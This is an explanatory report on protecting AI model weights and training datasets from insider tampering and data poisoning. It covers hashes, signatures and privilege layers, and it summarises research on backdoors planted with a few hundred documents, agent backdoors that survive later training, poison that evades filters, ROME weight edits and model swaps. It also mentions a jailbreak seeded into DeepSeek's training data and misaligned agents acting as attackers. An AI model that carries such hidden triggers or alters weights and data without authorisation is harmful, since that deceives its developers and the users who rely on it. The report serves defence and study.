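# Tamper protection for model weights and training datasets

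## Training data, weights and the people who can change them

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is stored as files of numbers, called weights, that determine how it behaves. A large language model has billions of them. A training program calculates the weights from training data, such as text, code and images. Tamper protection covers methods that stop people from changing the weights or training data without permission, or at least make the changes detectable. When ordinary software seems wrong, a programmer can read its source code line by line. Nobody writes down a model's behaviour in that way, so a change to the data or weights can alter what the model does while leaving little for a reviewer to find.

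The running example is an imaginary company whose model has 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each, or 140 GB. The company's training dataset is 10 TB, split into 10,000 files, called shards, of about 1 GB each. One of its administrators wants to change one shard without being detected. A shard is only a ten-thousandth of the data, but it could hold enough poisoned text to affect the model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on secret changes to AI systems, cites an experiment in which 250 poisoned documents, roughly a megabyte of text, planted a hidden behaviour in a model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a proposal for what AI companies should disclose to regulators, covers the risk that employees and contractors might use privileged access to modify models maliciously. It adds that even leading developers have acknowledged that they cannot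 yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as people working with a foreign intelligence service.

### From collected data to the running model

The American research organisation RAND notes in its report on securing model weights (2024) that training data often comes from public sources or commercial aggregators. Anyone who can edit a public web page or code repository therefore has, in a loose sense, write access to the dataset before it exists. Inserting harmful examples, often by such an open route, is called data poisoning. After the data is collected, filtering programs remove duplicates and unwanted material and write the rest into shards. At that point, write access is limited to the data engineers, the accounts that run the filters, and anyone who can change the filters' code.

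The shards should not change after filtering, because training only reads them. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, says an organisation has to guard the data against insiders as well as intruders from the moment it ingests them. If someone later has a good reason to alter an item, the guidance recommends storing the new version as a new entry and documenting the change.

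The weights are harder to keep fixed, because training works by changing them. The training program reads a batch of data, measures how badly the model predicts it, adjusts the weights, and repeats. It periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment, so that a crash does not lose the whole run's progress. A checkpoint for resuming training takes far more space than the model alone. *TierCheck* (2026), a paper on saving checkpoints efficiently, describes a common setup that uses 2 bytes per weight for the working copy, plus 12 bytes for a more precise copy and two running statistics that guide the updates. For the running example, a model with 70 billion weights, each full checkpoint takes 14 × 70 billion bytes, or 980 GB.

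*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of training on 504 graphics processors, tracked a storage system of about 2,252 TB for 55 days and found that accumulating checkpoints were the main reason it filled. Each checkpoint is a possible target, because a run that resumes from an altered checkpoint carries the alteration forward. The company cannot simply lock the folder, since the training job has to keep writing there.

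The people who run the storage can also write to it. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how the team behind Apertus, a Swiss open model, trained on a supercomputer whose file system it shared with unrelated jobs. The team eventually put its datasets on fast solid-state storage and its checkpoints on large hard disks. The operators of such a file system can normally access both, though they may have no role in developing the model.

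Further rounds of training follow, on smaller and more carefully chosen datasets. Companies usually keep this sequence private, but *Apertus 1.5* (2026) published its datasets and four versions of its 70-billion-weight model: the base weights, the weights after fine-tuning on example answers, the weights after reinforcement learning (training on scored answers) and the final weights. Finally, a release engineer or a deployment program copies the chosen checkpoint to the servers, which load it into memory and answer users. The deployment system and the servers' administrators can then write to the files, and anyone who controls the underlying machine can usually write to the copy in memory.

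At every stage more people can write than have any need to, and administrators make up much of the difference.

### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

*Data Integrity*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020), gives the usual definitions of the three aims of security. Confidentiality means keeping information from people with no right to it, integrity means guarding it against improper modification or destruction, and availability means keeping it accessible when someone needs it. Confidentiality fails if a rival gets a copy of the company's weights, and integrity fails if the administrator rewrites a shard.

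Confidentiality and integrity can fail separately. A thief who copies the weights breaches their confidentiality without changing them. Apertus deliberately gave up confidentiality by publishing its files, but anyone who downloads them still needs to know that they are the ones the project released. Encrypting the dataset does not guarantee its integrity, because an administrator who holds the key can decrypt a shard, edit it and encrypt it again.

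NIST's glossary gives about two dozen definitions of *integrity*. Under several of them, any unauthorised alteration destroys integrity, while under others the alteration must also go undetected. This section uses the strictest, which requires that data change "only in a specified and authorized manner", meaning that only people with permission have changed the data, and only in ways their permission covers. The administrator may well have permission to move shards between disks or to restore a damaged one from backup, but editing the text inside needs separate permission. A shard full of falsehoods still has integrity in this sense if it has been faithfully preserved. Banerjee and Aarne use the word more broadly, to include poisoned data that arrived from outside.

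Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity has had less attention than theft. Companies already have a financial reason to protect availability, because outages cost money immediately, and RAND's report covers confidentiality with a threat model and graded security levels, but Banerjee and Aarne find no equivalent for integrity. They are mostly right. RAND limits its report to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, and mentions integrity as important but out of scope. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later survey of expert opinion, is more mixed. It puts a national strategy to deter "theft or sabotage" at the top of its list, but the special hardware it calls for to protect weights is meant to prevent theft or misuse. The NSA guidance is fairly concrete about protecting datasets from alteration, but it deals with data rather than weights and is addressed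 mainly to organisations that use AI in their operations. The gap therefore looks widest for the weights of the largest models.

Defences against theft do not protect against tampering by insiders. RAND notes that the size of frontier models makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor, since a thief has to move terabytes of data. That monitoring would not detect an administrator who edits a shard in place, because no data leaves the network.

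### Refusing a change, revealing it, recovering from it

Smith (2011) reports in *Tamper Evidence*, an encyclopedia entry, that engineers who build secure devices regard "tamper-proof" as an aspiration and talk instead about tamper resistance, detection, response and evidence. The word is still used loosely elsewhere. For example, one item on the list from Gekker and colleagues has "tamper-proof" in its heading and "tamper-resistant" in its description.

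For files it helps to keep three aims apart:

- **Refusing.** Tamper-resistant storage turns the change down or makes it hard. The administrator types the command and gets an error.
- **Revealing.** With tamper-evident storage the command works, but the next check shows that the shard no longer matches what the company recorded.
- **Recovering.** The company has a good copy somewhere and can put it back.

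Cawthra and colleagues draw much the same lines when they list protecting, detecting and recovering as separate functions.

A company can block changes, check for them or keep clean backups without doing the other two. If it blocks changes but never checks, it won't notice when the administrator finds a way around the block. If it checks but has no clean copy, it can detect bad data but can't repair it. Backups are less useful without checks, because nobody knows there is anything to restore, and the next backup may overwrite the good shard with the altered one.

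If the check runs a week into training, putting the original shard back repairs the dataset, but the altered text may already have changed the weights. The company then has to go back to a checkpoint saved before the model trained on that shard, or start again if it no longer has one.

### Hashes, signatures and the trusted base

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 32-byte hash for a file of any size, and in practice changing a single bit of the file changes the hash. Hashes for all 10,000 shards would fit in 320 KB. *ASCENT* (2026), a paper on language models that handle long texts, describes an everyday use of hashes. Its configuration files record the size and SHA-256 hash of weight shards, and each experiment's program hashes the shards again before loading them and stops if anything differs. This check works well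 for detecting corrupted downloads. Whether it detects tampering by the administrator depends on where the list of hashes is stored, because someone who can edit both the shard and the list can make them match again.

A digital signature also shows who vouched for the data. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public one. A program uses the secret key to compute the signature from the data (usually from its hash), and anyone with the public key can check the result. The administrator can still edit a signed list of hashes, but can't produce a valid signature for the new version without the secret key. NSA recommends signing the original dataset and having each person who revises it sign the revision. According to NIST's *Integrity authentication* entry, a valid signature assures that the data has not changed since it was signed. It doesn't reveal whether somebody altered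 the shard before then.

All such checks depend on other things working properly, and these make up the trusted base. NIST's entry for *trusted computing base (TCB)* defines it as all the hardware, firmware and software mechanisms that enforce a security policy. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, quotes a definition with a practical test, which is whether a bug in a component could undo the security of the whole system. "Trusted" here means that the protection depends on these parts, whether or not they are trustworthy. For a hash check, the base includes the hashing program, the operating system that hands it the file, and the list of expected values. It also includes everyone who could alter any of these.

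### The ladder of privilege

The changes an administrator can make without being stopped or caught depend on which layer of the system they control. The layers form a rough hierarchy, and someone who controls a higher layer can usually bypass the rules that bind a lower one.

| Rung | Who stands there | What they can do to a shard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | A researcher with a login | Change it only if the file's permissions allow |
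| Root | The computer's administrator | Ignore those permissions |
| Operating-system kernel | Anyone who can put code into the system's core | Disable the checks, or show programs something other than what is on the disk |
| Hypervisor | Whoever runs the host beneath a virtual machine | Alter the machine's memory and disks from outside |
| Owner of the cloud account | Whoever holds the account's top login | Delete or replace the storage without logging in to the computer |
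| Storage provider | The staff and software behind the storage service | Change data underneath the service's own rules |
| Physical access | Someone standing in the data centre | Remove, swap or destroy disks; tamper with memory |

On Linux and similar systems, a process that runs as root bypasses the kernel's permission checks by design, while an ordinary user's process has to pass them, according to the Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)*. Linux can also divide root's power into separate units and withhold some of them. One unit allows loading new code into the kernel, so an administrator who has it can gain control of the kernel itself.

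A hypervisor is the software that lets several virtual machines share one physical computer. Reshetova and Bilbao, in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, write that the host traditionally has unlimited access to the data of the virtual machines it runs, and ANSSI says the same about cloud providers' access to the memory of their customers' machines. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, uses the name "root user" for the login that has complete access to a customer's account. This login is separate from root on a computer, and either may have no rights over what the other controls. ANSSI's list of attackers includes the chip's manufacturer and its suppliers, who might obtain the secret keys inside the hardware, as well as attackers with physical access.

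The ladder is only approximate. A technician who removes an encrypted disk can destroy the shard but cannot alter it to achieve a chosen effect. In a small company, one person may have root access and also own the cloud account. Programs can be on the ladder too. Banerjee and Aarne count misaligned AI agents among the possible attackers, and an agent running as root has root's powers.

Protections differ in whom they restrict and whom the company must still trust. Ordinary file permissions restrict the researcher but not an administrator who has root. A retention lock, with which a storage service refuses changes until a set date, can restrict root and sometimes the account's owner too, but the company still has to trust the provider. A signed list of hashes kept by another department does not restrict anyone. The administrator can still edit a shard, but the edit will be detected if somebody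 checks the hashes on a machine the administrator does not control.

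## Altered and poisoned training data

Harmful text can get into a company's training data shards in two ways. An administrator can paste it into a finished shard, which is tampering, an unauthorised change to stored data. Or a stranger can post it on a public website and wait for the company to collect it, which is data poisoning and requires no access to the company's files. The model learns the same thing from the text either way, but protections on the stored files only help against tampering.

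Poisoning has already happened outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was later trained on. The text gave users a way around the model's safety rules, and the researcher needed no access to DeepSeek's systems to plant it.

Some cases are harder to classify. Suppose a company compiles a dataset as a list of web addresses, and the owner of one page later edits it. This is poisoning, because the owner is free to edit the page and the list hasn't changed. But the company ends up training on content it never looked at, as it would if an administrator altered a shard. If the company recorded a hash of each page along with its address, the edited page won't match, and the company can reject it as it would an altered shard. A company that kept only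 the addresses has nothing to compare the new page with.

A labeller is someone the company pays to write example answers or to mark which of two answers is better. Labellers have permission to add labels, so access controls will not detect one who deliberately marks the worse answer. This report counts that as poisoning, because the false label came in through the normal channel and no stored data changed. It arguably also breaks integrity in the strict sense, since the permission covered only honest labels. If the same labeller reopens a colleague's finished work and flips the marks, that is tampering. A digital signature helps only with the tampering, because it would correctly confirm that the labeller wrote the false label.

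Banerjee and Aarne think that poisoning the data for later rounds of training mostly requires inside access, because that data usually comes from private sources. They note an exception when developers train on users' ratings, because anyone with an account can get the model to give bad answers and then give those answers a thumbs up.

### How many documents it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. That would make large models hard to poison, since 0.1% of the running example's 10 TB is 10 GB of text. The 250-document experiment mentioned earlier tested this assumption.

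Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They normally used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest size and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained some models of the two smaller sizes on half the normal amount and others on double, so the smallest training set had 6 billion tokens.

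The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when the trigger is present. In this case, the model was supposed to write normally unless the trigger appeared in its prompt, and then produce nonsense.

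The team tested for the backdoor by giving each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and measuring the perplexity of its output (roughly, how unpredictable the text is). They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The rise was above 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which made little difference. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data for the 13-billion-weight models.

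The same pattern appeared in smaller experiments with other behaviours. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, the team fine-tuned models to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

The 10 TB dataset in the running example holds about 2.5 trillion tokens, assuming four bytes per token. If 250 poisoned documents were still enough at that scale, they would make up about one token in six million. They would fit in the administrator's one shard and take up less than 0.2% of its text. Souly and colleagues found that an attack needs more poisoned documents when they are concentrated in a few training batches, but they saw this in batches that were at least 10% poison, so keeping all the poison in one shard probably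 wouldn't stop the attack from working.

Still, the figure of 250 does not necessarily hold for other models or planted behaviours. No model in this experiment was as large as the company's, which has 70 billion weights, and producing gibberish is about as simple as a planted behaviour gets. The team also measured the main backdoor straight after pretraining, the first and largest round of training, and did not check whether it would survive the later rounds that turn a raw model into an assistant. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

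### Whether a planted behaviour survives later training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied that question with a more dangerous behaviour. They asked whether poisoning only the pretraining data could make a finished AI agent, one that runs commands on a user's computer, download and run an attacker's program.

The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then trained each model on clean data in three further rounds, using example answers, preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. They tried two kinds of trigger. One was a string of rare characters that an attacker would have to slip into something the agent reads. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in an ordinary request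 from that company's staff.

| Model size | Success with the file-path trigger | Success with the rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures were measured after all training was complete. Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent issued the malicious command at least once, which favors the attacker. That criterion is reasonable for an agent that will encounter the trigger many times, but the largest model's 92.7% is not the share of individual attempts on which it obeyed.

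The clean training did very little to remove the backdoor. For the largest model with the file-path trigger, the attack succeeded 92.0% of the time after the first clean round and 92.7% after the last. The models almost never issued the command without the trigger, and their scores on ordinary tests matched those of unpoisoned models, so testing only for general ability would not have exposed the backdoor.

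Documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a plain fact worked much better than sample conversations in which an assistant acted it out (92.7% against 3.2% for the largest model and the file-path trigger). Such documents are also harder to filter out, because ordinary prose is harder to pick out than a transcript.

Hu and colleagues also used far more poison than Souly and colleagues, since a rate of 0.1% here means about 500,000 documents. When they cut that to 2,500 documents, using the rare-string trigger, success fell from 20.0% to 1.4%. The exact numbers are noisy, because each level had only one training run and an intermediate level had a success rate of just 0.8%. They didn't try the stronger file-path trigger with so few documents. A few hundred documents can plant a crude behaviour, but a specific action that has to survive several rounds of training seems to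 need many more, so I wouldn't infer a single threshold from the two studies.

Fine-tuning on clean data may remove the effects of milder kinds of poison. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained small models on data containing text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. All the poisoned models leaned towards the favoured company after pretraining. Clean fine-tuning then removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. With 0.1% poison, a model of 65 million weights kept about 40% of the shift, while the models of 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning often involves opinions but seldom involves a rule about one unusual trigger, though neither team tested this.

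Poison can also simply make a model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how the damage grows with the share of poison. They compared poisoned and clean models on the same clean text and measured the relative increase in perplexity, Δ. It roughly followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C·εᵃ

where ε is the share of the training data that is poison, and C and a are fitted numbers. The surprise was that the exponent a was not a whole number. In a smooth model of training it should usually be 2. A small amount of poison moves the trained weights by a distance proportional to ε. The clean model sits at the bottom of a valley, where the error grows with the square of the distance, so the damage should grow with ε².

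Halder and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to data in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. A learner that limits the influence of extreme examples shuts out some poison but also loses some of this information. The best balance between these effects gives fractional exponents. In their simplified model, the exponent also depends on how much data there is relative to the size of the problem. If q describes how quickly extreme examples become rare, the exponent is q/(q + 2) when data and problem size grow together, and 2 − 2/q when data is plentiful. For q = 3, the exponents are 0.6 and about 1.33. Removing nine-tenths of the poison would cut the damage by a factor of about 4 in the first case and about 21 in the second, compared with 100 under the smooth theory.

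So partial cleaning may help less than a developer would expect. The theory doesn't directly apply to backdoors, though, because it concerns general quality and the experiments behind it used more poison than a typical backdoor attack. Checking for a drop in quality helps detect crude sabotage, but it would not have caught the models that Hu and colleagues poisoned.

### What a filter has to catch

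If a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough, a filter has to catch nearly all poisoned documents. An attacker who needs n poisoned documents in the training set, each with probability p of getting there, must plant about n/p. If n is 250 and a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, p is 0.001 and the attacker must plant about 250,000.

| Share of poison the filter catches | Documents to plant for 250 to get through |
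|---|---|
| None | 250 |
| 90% | 2,500 |
| 99% | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | 250,000 |
| 99.99% | 2,500,000 |

This calculation takes 250 as the number of poisoned documents needed, which Souly and colleagues established only for a simple backdoor. It also assumes that the company collects every planted document, and that the filter catches each one independently and with the same probability. But if the documents resemble each other, a filter that catches one may catch nearly all of them. If the attacker finds a style that the filter misses, planting 250 might be enough. The figures are also averages. An attacker who plants 250,000 documents falls short about half the time, and would need to plant roughly 280,000 for a 95% chance of success.

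Graf and colleagues estimated how often an attempt to insert text into training data through comments on public web pages would succeed. They examined 181,857 pages from a large public web crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They simulated adding comments, without posting anything on real sites. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters of an open data-processing pipeline. Multiplying the three rates gives a success rate of 0.13% per page. At that rate, inserting 250 documents would take attempts on about 192,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider within reach of automated posting.

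Most of that difficulty comes from pages that have no comments. On pages that do, about 4% of the added comments survived extraction and filtering. The filters were designed to remove spam, foreign-language text and low-quality writing, not to detect poison. The estimate may still be too favourable to the attacker. The added comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the poisoned documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 short comments might not have the same effect. Some websites would also block automated posts.

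The catch rate also depends on the kind of poison. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removed gibberish-style attacks but kept about two-thirds of the false claims meant to change a model's opinions.

Some poisoned data gets past filters built specifically to find it. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to answer everyday questions briefly, while secretly instructing it to love a particular target, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it. The remaining answers looked harmless. For example, the full answer to a request to explain what an API is was "A software intermediary." Other models trained on these answers still came to favour the target, including models from a different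 developer.

The team then tried to filter out the poisoned examples by looking for unusual word counts and by using a language model as a judge. In some tests, they told the judge exactly how the attack worked and what its target was. Each filter caught less than 6% of the poisoned examples and flagged clean data about as often, although the same methods had caught every poisoned example in several older attacks. When GPT-4.1 was trained on the pro-Catholicism data with a random tenth of the examples removed, it named Catholicism in 64% of answers to questions about its favourite things. The figure was 66% when the fully informed judge had filtered the data, and 44% when another model had paraphrased every answer in the training data.

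The attack survived eleven defences that work on the data, with one partial exception. A classifier that Draganov and colleagues trained on real examples of the poison stopped the attack for one of the four targets, Stalin, in the model they tested, but a real defender would rarely have such examples. Questioning the finished models directly worked better. It raised suspicions about every openly biased model they checked, but also about 30% of clean ones, and it worked much less well when they made the bias appear only in response to a trigger.

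This attack does not fit the n/p formula, because its success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Most of the team's datasets were entirely poisoned, and even the version with a trigger was half poisoned. Neither a stranger leaving web comments nor an administrator with one shard out of 10,000 could poison that large a share of pretraining data. The more realistic danger is a small fine-tuning dataset, which an outside supplier may produce entirely and which may fit in a single file.

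The administrator can edit a shard after filtering has finished, so p is close to 1 and 250 poisoned documents are enough. If the filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker without write access to the finished shards needs a thousand times as many. That is a good reason to protect the shards from the moment the filter writes them, although this does nothing about poison that the filter missed.

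### Pages that change after someone lists them

A filter is also of little use if the data changes between inspection and training. For years, large image datasets had this weakness. Their publishers often could not distribute billions of pictures because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, so they published lists of web addresses with captions. Everyone who wanted the dataset had to download the pictures again, sometimes years later.

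Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, used the name split-view poisoning for attacks in which a dataset's publisher and its later users see different content at the same web address. An attacker can do this without breaking into a website, by buying an expired domain name and changing what its old addresses return. The team calculated that for $60 someone could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular datasets.

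The researchers bought some of the expired domains and recorded over 800 downloads of datasets that an attacker could have poisoned, but they poisoned no public data themselves. In a private test, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of a dataset, and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified a chosen picture in the intended way 60% of the time. They also looked for signs of real attacks and found none.

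The remedy was to publish a SHA-256 hash of each image alongside its address. The downloading program hashes each image it receives and discards any whose hash doesn't match the published one. The publishers of six datasets adopted this after the team contacted them, and the team added a hash-checking option to the most popular downloading program.

Each hash has to match the image that the publisher originally collected. COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that someone could have bought for less than $1,000. Hashing the images at those addresses on release day could have recorded an attacker's image as the correct one. The publisher must also be honest and protect the list of hashes, and people who download the data must check the images against it. Two older face datasets had published hashes for years,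 but most of the download scripts that Carlini and colleagues examined ignored them.

Per-item hashes can lead to harmless data being rejected, because websites also change images for ordinary reasons. A site may shrink its images, crop them or save them in another format, and each of these changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues had an original copy of a dataset of 3.3 million images from 2018, and downloaded it again in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. A strict check would have rejected the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still online, though nearly all of them were presumably harmless.

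One alternative is a perceptual hash, which changes little or not at all when a picture changes slightly. It would keep more of the harmless images, but it would again expose the dataset to attackers, who can design a poisoned image to match. Text has a similar trade-off. A page with a new date in its footer no longer matches its old hash, but a looser comparison could let through a few malicious sentences.

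The company in the running example can avoid much of this by keeping its own copy of everything it downloads. Later changes to the original pages, honest or not, don't affect the text already in its shards. The hashes then protect that copy against the company's own administrator.

### Why a lock preserves poison

However, a fixed copy can preserve malicious edits, as Carlini and colleagues showed with Wikipedia. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but many AI developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia publishes on a schedule. If a malicious edit is present when the snapshot program reaches the page, it stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the live site a minute later. From past editing records, the team estimated that a well-timed attacker could have got malicious edits to 6.5% of English articles into a snapshot, ignoring limits such as account bans.

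Locking a dataset also preserves any poisoned data already in it. Suppose a company filters its text, writes the 10,000 shards to immutable storage, and records their hashes. If 250 poisoned documents got through the filter the week before, the storage will protect them too. Every later hash check will pass because the shards haven't changed, but matching hashes aren't evidence that the data is safe.

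The lock also prevents anyone who finds poisoned data from deleting it from the shard. They have to write a new version without it, as the NSA guidance recommends for any legitimate change. The old version should stay out of future training runs, so the training program needs a record of which version is current.

Waiting before locking the data would allow time to remove some poison. Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikipedia hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. They estimated that when editors remove vandalism, they do so within five minutes about 50% of the time and within a day about 90% of the time. However, the administrator could also edit the company's shards while they stay open for corrections. The company would do better to lock the raw data on arrival and make each correction in a new, separately locked version.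 This takes more storage, but it allows cleaning while preventing the administrator from editing the locked data.

A working lock narrows down when a shard was poisoned, because any poison in it must predate the lock. Investigators can also search the unchanged copy for more poison. An administrator who wants to alter the data has to act before the lock is applied, by changing the incoming files or the filter's code, and if this succeeds, the lock will preserve the altered text.

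## Altered weights, and which changes count as unauthorised

An administrator who is too late to alter the training data can still alter the weights. In the running example these are 140 GB of files, and a change to them takes effect as soon as the servers load the new version, with no training run in between. The administrator could damage the numbers at random, edit one part of the model to change a single behaviour, or replace the whole model with one trained elsewhere. (An attacker can also flip individual bits while the model is in a computer's memory, which leaves the stored files unchanged.)

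### Crude damage

The simplest way to sabotage a model is to set some of its weights to zero or add random noise to them. Banerjee and Aarne consider both easy to detect. Anyone who inspects the weights can see that too many are zero. Noise makes the model worse at predicting text, so its loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, rises sharply. Developers routinely record the loss with each checkpoint, so they can measure it again and compare the two values.

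That is right, but someone has to make the comparison on the copy the servers are using. If the company tests a checkpoint on Monday and the administrator adds noise to the servers' copy on Tuesday, Monday's test won't detect the change. Users may complain that the model has got worse, but the engineers will probably look for a software fault first.

### Editing a single fact

In 2022 Meng and colleagues introduced a much more precise method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). A language model has dozens of layers, and ROME changes one large grid of weights, a matrix W, in one of them. When the model reads "the Eiffel Tower", this matrix receives a list of numbers k that represents the tower. It turns k into another list, Wk, which helps later layers arrive at "Paris". ROME replaces W with

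W′ = W + uvᵀ

where u and v are two lists of numbers. For any input k, the new output is Wk + u(v·k). ROME chooses v so that v·k is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and close to 0 for other subjects. It sets u to the difference between the existing output for the tower and one that leads to "Rome". The model then places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and most of its other answers stay the same.

The edit has a small effect, but it slightly changes nearly every number in the matrix. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, one such matrix holds about 67 million weights, or 1% of the model.

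A year later, in *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin used ROME to make GPT-J answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. They uploaded the result to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of GPT-J's real developer, EleutherAI. The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a test of how models handle toxic language, differed from the original's by 0.1%.

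This result shows less than it seems to, because a test for toxic language would be unlikely to detect a false answer about the moon landing. Huynh and Hardouin were also promoting a product for tracing where models come from. Their main point still holds, because a tester can't ask about every fact, even though anyone who asks the model about the moon landing will find the false answer.

ROME changed only one fact at a time, and only in one direction. After an edit to "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", the model could still give the old answer to a question that started from the Space Needle. Meng and colleagues soon extended the method to many facts at once, and others have tried it on opinions. *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, applied ROME and other editing methods to moral judgments, mostly in GPT2-XL, a small and now very old model.

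Banerjee and Aarne's reasons for calling direct changes to the weights easy to detect don't apply to edits like these, which they don't discuss. A ROME edit leaves no suspicious zeros, and changing one fact will barely affect the loss on ordinary text.

However, a targeted edit can leave other traces. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to work out what an attacker had planted from the edited weights, without the original matrix or any hint of the subject. They made 600 edited matrices, each with a different fact changed, trained part of the model to read a matrix and name the planted answer, and then tested it on new edits.

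They also tried to undo the edits using singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple pieces ordered by strength. The planted answer has to be unusually prominent to override the old one, so much of the edit should be in the strongest pieces. They removed up to 15 of the strongest pieces and checked whether the original answer came back.

| Model | Planted answer identified | Original answer restored, at the best setting |
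|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99.4% | 94.5% |
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | 97.6% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 96.5% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 91.2% | 62.9% |

A specialist can often find a ROME edit, though results were weaker on the newer models. On Qwen2.5, about a quarter of the planted answers survived even after the team removed the strongest pieces. The detector also had 600 examples of the kind of edit it was looking for, whereas a real defender would first have to guess the editing method. Youssef and colleagues think detection works so well because ROME makes the planted answer far more likely than it needs to be. A gentler edit might be harder to find.

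The company in the running example has an easier option if it kept a good copy of the weights. It can compare the two files, which will show any difference.

### Swapping the whole file

Banerjee and Aarne are more worried about a model swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model separately and substitutes it for the real one. They don't argue the point at length, but a swap can be harder to detect than crude damage. The replacement is properly trained, so it has no zeroed weights and its loss can look normal. The attacker can also test it in private and adjust it until it passes the checks the company is likely to run.

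If the attacker trains a copy of the company's own model a little further, the number and format of the weights stay the same, so the files would be the same size. Copying 140 GB over a 10-gigabit network connection takes about two minutes. Hu and colleagues trained backdoored agents that scored as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so routine testing after the swap might find nothing.

The hard part is making the replacement, because the administrator needs a copy of the weights and somewhere to train it. Copying 140 GB of weights out of the building could set off the monitoring that companies use against theft. Training on the company's own processors would avoid that, but the job would appear in their usage records. If the company built its model on a public one, the administrator could avoid both problems by training the public version elsewhere, though the result might differ noticeably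 from the company's model.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend checksums (hashes) of the weights, signed checkpoints, and a check at each stage of where the model came from. A hash check works equally well against all three kinds of change because it doesn't depend on how the altered model behaves.

They still rank every direct change to the weights below data poisoning. This makes sense for attackers in general, since a stranger can poison a web page but can't write to the company's storage. I think the order is reversed for an administrator, because poisoned text has to survive the rest of training and may not work, while someone who swaps the model knows exactly what they are installing.

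### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

There is a mathematical reason to prefer guarding files to inspecting models. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to decide which loans to approve. The firm plants a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key work out how to get a loan approved by making a tiny change to the application, such as altering the last digits of the amount. The bank tests the classifier on other applications and finds it accurate.

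In this definition, honest training produces a classifier h, while dishonest training produces a different classifier, h̃, and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can take any input x and quickly find a very similar input x′ to which h̃ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell h̃ from h. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size, so trying every possible key does not count.

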